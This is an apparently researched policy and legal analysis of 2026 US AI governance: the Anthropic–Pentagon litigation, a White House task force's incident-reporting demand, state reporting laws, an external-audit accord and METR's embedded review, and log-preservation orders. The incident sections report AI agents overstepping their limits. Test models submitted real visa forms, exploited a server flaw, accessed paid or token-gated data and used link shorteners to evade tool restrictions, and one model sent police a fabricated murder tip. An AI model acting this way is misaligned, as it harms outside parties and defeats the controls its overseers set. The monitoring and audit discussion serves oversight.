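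Judge Lin relied heavily on the department's own words. Michael's memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen, and nobody in the department had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. The government then had to prove that it would have acted even if Anthropic had kept quiet, and she found that it had not proved this. The government's lawyers had said that the fear of sabotage would remain whatever the contract allowed, which suggested to her that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the clause.

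Katsas thought the heart of the dispute "was contractual", based on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department had still given it a large contract. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only when he refused the clause.

His timeline is good evidence that the department was not punishing Anthropic for its general views on AI. It is weaker evidence about the final days, when Amodei refused the clause and publicised his refusal in the same statement. The memo's complaints about the press suggest that the publicity influenced the department, though perhaps not enough to change the outcome.

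**Due process.** Judge Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Because she found no emergency, she held that the government owed the company notice and a chance to respond before it acted. Anthropic could have explained, for instance, that it had no way to switch off a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the department told Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. In its brief to that court, Anthropic (2026) noted that it did not receive the § 4713 determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

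The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile than the statutory ones, but the courts reviewed different sets of acts. Judge Lin also reviewed the president's ban on all federal use and Hegseth's attempted boycott, which look much more like punishment than a purchasing decision does.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a supply-chain risk.

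The full D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) cited that record as a sign that the court would probably rehear Anthropic's case. The rehearing request was still pending in mid-November, and the § 4713 exclusion remained in force.

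In California, Judge Lin had decided to set aside the § 3252 label and issue a permanent injunction. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. An appeal against her March order had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

### NSPM-11 and the government as customer

In early June 2026, while both cases were pending, President Trump addressed vendor control more generally in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. Its instruction to end contracts with firms at odds with its AI policies relies on the government's power as a customer. An agency could use it to drop a developer that insists on limits like Anthropic's without calling the company a saboteur or telling contractors to avoid it. Judge Lin's ruling does not prevent this, because she did not require the department to buy Claude and allowed it to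 end its contracts lawfully.

A developer that lost a contract this way could still claim retaliation, but would probably face a harder test. When the government acts as a customer, courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations. Judge Lin held that this test did not apply to the measures against Anthropic because they went far beyond ending a contract.

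## The October 2026 demand to report and repair AI incidents

On 9 October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told every AI company to report incidents involving its models immediately and to repair any harm. The Force's leaders called this "not optional", but they cited no law and named no penalty, so the demand was informal. Incidents involving Anthropic prompted it. One of the Force's leaders was Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had supported Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk.

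### The visa forms and the homicide tip

Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A State Department official said the model filed one visa application in May and nineteen in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The official said nobody had hacked the department's systems.

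The false tip came from a different test. On 18 July the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and included a tip form run by the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

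The police first learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The company discovered these incidents in late September, during a review of its models' activity that it had begun in July, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*).

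Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on the day of the Force's demand. It describes four kinds of behaviour: the company's models had submitted real forms, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic attributes most of this to "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish a task works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

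Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. The company was assessing its own conduct, but the State Department and the police gave similar accounts of how the cases affected them. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and said it was changing how it trains its models.

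### What the Force asked for

Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms on 8 October and contacted the Force the next day. The Force replied with a public statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full. It told all AI companies to:

- disclose incidents involving their models immediately;
- take "swift, decisive action to remedy any and all harm";
- cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement;
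- put safeguards in place to stop the same failures from happening again, and work on this with the owners of the affected systems.

The first demand is the hardest to follow because the Force did not define an incident. Read literally, the word could cover a break-in at a hospital or a chatbot's wrong answer about a train timetable. The Force also did not say when the duty to report "immediately" begins. Hoefer identifies at least three possible starting points in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic was nearly twelve weeks late if the time runs from the event, but perhaps one or two weeks late if it runs from discovery.

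The Force also wanted Anthropic to give "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Anthropic had left the organisations' names out of its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A developer can tell a website's owner about a flaw immediately, but telling the public at the same time may let attackers exploit it before the owner has fixed it, and the Force's demand includes no exception for such cases.

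The demand to remedy harm is reasonable, but there was little harm to remedy in the visa case because the department had not processed any of the forms. The Force nevertheless described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and nothing public suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew what the model was doing. The main federal hacking statute also requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that companies are mostly not liable when their agents hack on their own.

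The Force cited no legal basis for the demand, but mentioned a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, apparently the September accord, which President Trump has called "morally binding". It warned that it would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs, but did not say how it would respond to them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

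### The Force's members and Michael's reporting system

Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

Some of these officials have considerable power in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and Michael had already helped to exclude Anthropic from Pentagon contracts. A developer that ignored the Force would not break any rule the Force had made, but it might later have to deal with the same officials in those other jobs.

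The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI that should end around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

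They gave Michael the job of building a reporting system that would warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. He could use it to add details that the 9 October statement lacked, such as a definition, a deadline and an address for reports. He had not visibly changed companies' duties by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

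On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that is more precise than the Force's statement. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but made one reasonably foreseeable or imminent. The agencies also opened channels for companies to report both. Cases in which an attacker tricked the agent don't count as control incidents, because the attacker is the cause.

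Hoefer thinks the visa forms look a lot like a control incident, and this seems right, since the model left the practice environment for a live government site. The homicide tip is harder to classify because, although Haiku 4.5 invented a witness statement, Anthropic had told it to make up tasks and had not forbidden it to submit forms. Whether it compromised a control depends on whether a false tip to the police counts as "destructive". Even a careful definition will leave companies with such decisions, which is a reason to ask them to report near-misses as well.

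Companies also have a reason to be less than candid, because a useful report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. The Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This would encourage early reports, but agencies cannot waive private claims by people a model has harmed. If the protection were too broad, a careless developer could also escape punishment by reporting its own failures first.

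### What California and New York require

No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model has broken out of a test, so American reporting duties come mainly from state laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first such law for frontier developers. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which was signed that December and later amended to resemble California's law. The two laws compare with the Force's demand as follows.

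| | The Force's demand | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | "Incidents", with no definition | Critical safety incidents | Essentially the same |
| Deadline | "Immediately" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Not specified for companies in general | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
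| Highest fine | None stated | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 9 October 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

In both states the attorney general must sue to obtain a fine, so a developer can contest the facts and the law before paying. Illinois has a similar statute, SB 315, which also has a 72-hour deadline and takes effect at the start of 2027.

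The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. SB 53 covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

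Under this law, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident. That includes OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the most serious breakout of the year.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the duties in those laws stand unless Congress or a court removes them. If the administration succeeded before Michael's system had legal force, developers would have fewer enforceable reporting duties than when the Force called reporting a "critical national security obligation".

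SB 53 also lets California's emergency office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules if it is at least as strict. A developer that chose the federal standard would then violate state law by failing to meet it. Breaking Michael's protocol could therefore carry a penalty in California without any act of Congress, though he would have to write the protocol to qualify as a substitute.

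### Would Anthropic have had to report the visa forms?

Anthropic almost certainly had no duty to report the visa forms under SB 53. The forms caused no death or injury, twenty incomplete applications fall far short of a catastrophe, and nobody had taken the model's weights. The fourth category is deception of the developer. The model ignored the limits of its exercise, but there is no public evidence that it tried to hide this from Anthropic. The test setting would not have exempted the incident, because the test was not designed to provoke deception.

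The link-shortening episodes come closer to the fourth category because the models were getting around a limit on one of their tools. But getting around a limit does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone, and it would be hard to argue that fetching a forbidden web page made a disaster materially more likely.

The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its definition would have led to the same answer. The version that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 would have come closer to covering the visa forms. Its list of possible safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which describes the case well. But the incident also had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths. Twenty visa forms do not obviously provide that evidence, though one could argue that a model that strays from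 a practice form to a real one might also stray from a practice version of a more dangerous system to the real one.

If the forms had counted as incidents, and Anthropic had reported them to both states on the day it told the State Department, it would have met California's fifteen-day limit as long as it had discovered them on or after 23 September. It would have met New York's 72-hour limit only if it had taken until 5 October to determine that they were incidents. A company can therefore gain time under New York's rule, which looks stricter, by investigating slowly.

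Neither deadline would have shortened the longest delay, from the first form in May to the discovery in September. A duty to report known incidents is of limited use if a company doesn't monitor its models closely enough to find them. The Force's fourth demand, for safeguards against recurrence, addresses this problem better than the state deadlines do. The Force did not explicitly ask for better monitoring, but Anthropic made it the condition for restoring its tests' internet access.

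### When informal pressure violates the Constitution

The First Amendment can limit pressure of this kind even when officials have no power to punish. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of books it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped filling orders for the listed books. The Court held that the commission had in effect created an unconstitutional system of censorship. So the Force could not defend a demand for censorship by saying it has no legal authority.

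In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim against Maria Vullo, New York's former financial regulator. The association alleged that she had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held that an official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not coerce a private company into punishing the group's speech. They distinguished persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone, her regulatory authority, how the company understood her message and whether she mentioned adverse consequences.

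By these standards, the Force's statement looks fairly coercive. Its leaders said that the process was not optional and that they would not tolerate failures, though they named no specific consequence. They have little authority as a task force but a good deal in their own agencies, and Anthropic had seen in June what officials could do after a difficult phone call.

But coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment. The officials in Rhode Island and New York allegedly wanted to suppress expression, whereas the Force wanted companies to stop their software from filing false forms and to repair the damage. Its demand targeted conduct, so a company that objected would need a different argument, such as that Congress never gave the Force this power.

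The demand to disclose involves speech, since companies would be publishing something. Courts have generally let governments require businesses to state plain facts about their own products, as the Supreme Court did for lawyers' advertisements in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). They are more suspicious when a government requires a company to give its views on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation.

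A law requiring Anthropic to report how many visa forms a model submitted, and on what dates, would probably survive a court challenge because those are plain facts. A requirement to call the episode "fraudulent" would be more doubtful, because Anthropic could reasonably dispute the word.

The pressure cases would matter more if the Force asked a developer to suppress speech. If officials told a developer to withhold an incident report because it embarrassed the government, or to drop a researcher who had criticised them, the developer could rely on *Bantam Books* almost directly. If officials used a minor incident as a pretext to punish the developer for its opinions, it could also bring a retaliation claim, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon with mixed results.

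Someone other than the developer would find it harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure caused the removals that harmed them, or was likely to cause more. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials.

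A researcher who lost access to a model because its developer had tightened controls after the Force's demand would likewise struggle to prove that the government was responsible. Anthropic reported the visa forms before the Force issued its statement, and it had its own reasons to cut its tests off from the internet. The company could more easily show that the pressure was aimed at it, but it would have to sue officials whose goodwill it needs.

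### The argument for acting first

The best argument for the Force's approach is its speed. Legislators wrote the state definitions in 2025, when few people expected a model to file visa applications, and they set thresholds that this year's incidents have not clearly met. The Force responded within a day of the State Department learning about the forms. A formal rule would have taken months, and Congress may never agree on a statute. An official may also see little point in waiting for a court order when a company doesn't need one to telephone a website's owner.

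Earlier cases in 2026 support the view that companies needed pressure to report incidents promptly. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to disclose publicly that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

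This is a good argument for the Force's first response but a weaker one for leaving the duty informal. A company that wants to be seen as responsible will probably report anyway, but one that prefers to keep quiet faces no fine and can say in good faith that it did not think a minor event was an "incident". The longer the demand remains undefined, the more compliance depends on how much each developer needs the government's favour, which differs greatly between a defence contractor and a small start-up.

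Officials can also act fast under a statute, as CISA did in its emergency directive on Cisco devices. Congress could give an agency a similar power to demand an incident report from a developer within hours. The law could define incidents to include close calls and let a court hear objections afterwards.

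## External auditors under the White House accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, ten days before the Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports. The companies agreed to have independent auditors check how they control their models. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although the administration has since added dates to it.

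### What the companies signed

The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems or reaching them in unintended ways.
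- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Microsoft's absence is a little surprising. Eleven days earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had credited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other executives with calling for outside evaluators.

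Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". According to the text, laws or regulations might eventually codify the measures, but the companies committed to them regardless. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation.

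The president seemed less sure about outside inspection. He told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The administration announced no means of enforcing the pledge.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord contained no deadlines, but the Force and all six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

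The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar objection to an earlier blueprint for federal AI rules, arguing that the obligations it listed, including third-party audits, had to be met in sequence and had unstated prerequisites. An auditor hired in December could spend January learning how a company works, so the order is not absurd. But no date has been set for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out, and a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

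The auditor's job has also become less clear. The accord calls for an assessment of whether controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". An auditor can assess controls in an annual visit but would need to work continuously to monitor a model.

### What an audit has to settle

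An external auditor could test the model, check the company's controls, or assess whether those controls would be adequate even if they worked perfectly. Under the accord, auditors check the controls. That is sensible for incidents like the one involving Anthropic's visa forms, which happened in internal testing and which a test of the finished product would have missed. But a company can pass the audit by faithfully following a weak procedure. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for audits to also cover the models, serious incidents, and the company's training and oversight practices.

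An auditor using a public account sees only released models with their safeguards on. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that AI agents are harder to predict and contain because they choose their own strategies, and that tests of them must be hard to game. Several developers have voluntarily let outsiders test models before release. Auditing a company's controls also requires monitoring records and conversations with staff. When the nonprofit METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The accord does not guarantee any of this access, or say whether auditors may examine models that a company uses only internally.

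Financial auditors check accounts against published accounting rules, but frontier AI has no equivalent. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the December commitment refers to "minimum internal standards", so each company may be audited against its own rules. The accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who audits the AI auditors, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from an accreditation rule.

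Companies normally pay the auditors they hire, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would bar payments that depend on the findings, as well as other significant business between the auditor and the company. But an auditor paid a fixed fee may still hope to be hired again. An evaluator can refuse payment, but it then needs donors and can take on only as much work as they fund.

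The accord is clearer about who reads the results. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord includes no promise to give the government or the public a copy. The committee's independence will vary by company. At Meta, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and so can replace directors.

If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses agents that move from a test onto the live internet, the committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes this. Under the accord, though, the company could keep running the tests in the meantime, take as long as it liked to fix the monitoring, and tell nobody outside the company.

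### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic had already gone further than the accord in some of these respects. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that six METR staff had access much like that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

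METR had by then been working at the company for two months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

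The assessment concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice and fix problems. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

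The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader would probably have pictured a figure well below two and could not have known about the company's doubts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. No test of the public model would have revealed this, because the evidence was in a document and in company data.

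On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended share-offering filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It is unclear whether METR's review influenced that decision.

### What Anthropic redacted

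By METR's own estimate, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Outsiders can do little to narrow that range. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

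Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the two November publications, which is a much broader right than "narrow" suggests. The company described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how one laboratory speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same, but it applies to most of what an auditor of this subject would want to publish.

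METR kept the right to share its main conclusions about risk, reveal that redactions had taken place, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it. Two weeks earlier, Aswad (2026) had asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

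### OpenAI's four assessors

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Transluce and Goodfire study the inner workings of models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Both companies can therefore remove material from a report, but neither can veto publication outright. OpenAI can also ask for a delay, and a long one could do more damage than redaction, because a report on a model's faults is much less useful after the company has replaced the model. An agreed scope can also limit what the public learns, because auditors can't report on questions they weren't allowed to investigate.

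OpenAI's use of several assessors has an advantage over relying on one. If Apollo and METR read the same evidence differently and said so publicly, outsiders would learn that the evidence was ambiguous. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum recommends using several evaluators and wants companies to let them reveal where they disagree with one another and with staff. But it also demands that evaluators keep full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with either company's right to redact.

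It is uncertain whether these arrangements meet the December deadline. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", but the December commitment mentions only an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. An evaluator investigates an open question, such as how fast research is accelerating, and may answer with a wide range of estimates, while an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's practices meet a set of criteria.

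Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than the choice of title. METR spent about half a person-year on one question at one company. All six signatories need an auditor by the same date, and few people outside the frontier developers understand frontier models.

### Can a voluntary audit become binding?

No signatory faces a penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). But a public promise can create legal duties for the company that makes it, under laws against misleading people.

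The Federal Trade Commission has often treated it as deception when companies broke their published privacy promises. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the Force's meeting with the companies on 3 December, so he would probably know what they agreed to. A first offence generally leads to an order rather than a fine, but breaking the order can be expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order.

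To win, the Commission would have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. A hospital that chose a model because its developer advertised independent audits would be such a customer, but most chatbot users have probably never heard of the accord. Ferguson would also have to want to sue, and when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Commission.

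Investors can also sue over false statements. Google's parent, Meta and Nvidia all have public shareholders, and the main anti-fraud rule also covers sales of private shares. The investors would have to prove, among other things, that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly about something important and that they lost money as a result. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague aspirations, so a commitment to "aim" for a board meeting would be a weak basis for a suit. A company that falsely said it had hired an independent auditor would face a real legal risk, because that is a statement of fact.

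These laws punish a company for lying about an audit but not for failing to have one. If OpenAI announced on 1 January that it had not found a suitable auditor, it would have broken its promise without deceiving anyone. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure silence, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish less about its audits, which would defeat much of the purpose of the audits.

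California's SB 53 offers a more direct way to enforce audit commitments. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors, and the state can seek fines if they don't follow it. A company that committed to an annual external audit in its framework could be fined for skipping one, even if it admitted doing so. It could avoid the fine by amending the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

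For now, the likeliest cost of missing a date is the administration's displeasure, as it is for ignoring the Force's demand for incident reports.

### An audit required by law

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, settles most of what the accord leaves open. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content. The company must give the auditors all relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions.

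The Act also bars a firm from auditing a company if it has sold that company other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, and from charging a fee that depends on the result. After ten consecutive years, another firm must take over.

The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the report must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to explain how it will carry them out, or to justify refusing and say what it will do instead. If it breaches these duties, the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

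It differs most usefully from METR's reports in how it handles confidential material. A company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, and may remove confidential or security-sensitive material from the public version. But it must send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. Under a rule like this, Anthropic could have kept its research methods from competitors, and officials could have checked whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions.

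Even so, European platforms choose their own auditors, so the auditors still have an incentive to be lenient. The law also leaves auditors to judge whether a platform's measures against risk are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An auditor at a frontier developer would face the same difficulty, since nobody has yet agreed, for example, how many escaped agents a monitoring system can miss and still count as working.

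## Orders to keep logs and user data

Auditors and investigators can only examine records that a company has kept. AI companies routinely delete records of how people use their models, because users ask them to or because they have promised business customers that they will. An order to keep logs overrides those requests and promises. The broadest order so far came in a copyright suit, where a judge required OpenAI for more than four months in 2025 to keep conversations that its users had deleted.

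### What a provider can record

The provider of a hosted model can record every prompt and answer. If the model works as an agent, the provider can also record the actions the model takes with its tools.

| Record | What an investigator can learn | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Whether the model gave dangerous help or copied someone's work | Illnesses, business plans, legal advice |
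| Account data | Who was asking, and whether several accounts belong to one person | Names, payment details, locations |
| Tool actions, such as pages opened and commands run | What an agent did, and in what order | The user's files and passwords, and outsiders' data |
| Internal test runs | How the model behaved when only the developer was using it | Mostly the developer's own secrets |

The records are most useful when combined. A request to find a flaw in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker, and account data may be the only way to tell which of them sent it. But combining records also makes them more sensitive, since a question about HIV treatment reveals little until it is linked to a name. Users face some risk even if nobody at the company reads the records, because a thief can steal them or a court can demand them.

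### The preservation order against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT reproduced the articles for users. Users' chats were evidence for the second claim. OpenAI normally keeps consumers' chats, but it erases "temporary chats" and chats that users delete within 30 days.

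In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request to make OpenAI keep everything. But she asked about a hypothetical user who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, then deleted the evidence after hearing about the lawsuit. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

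The order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). A patient who had typed symptoms into the free version, for example, could not delete that chat. The order also covered most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). It did not affect ChatGPT's Enterprise and university versions or API customers with zero-retention contracts, so a hospital with an Enterprise account could still delete its chats.

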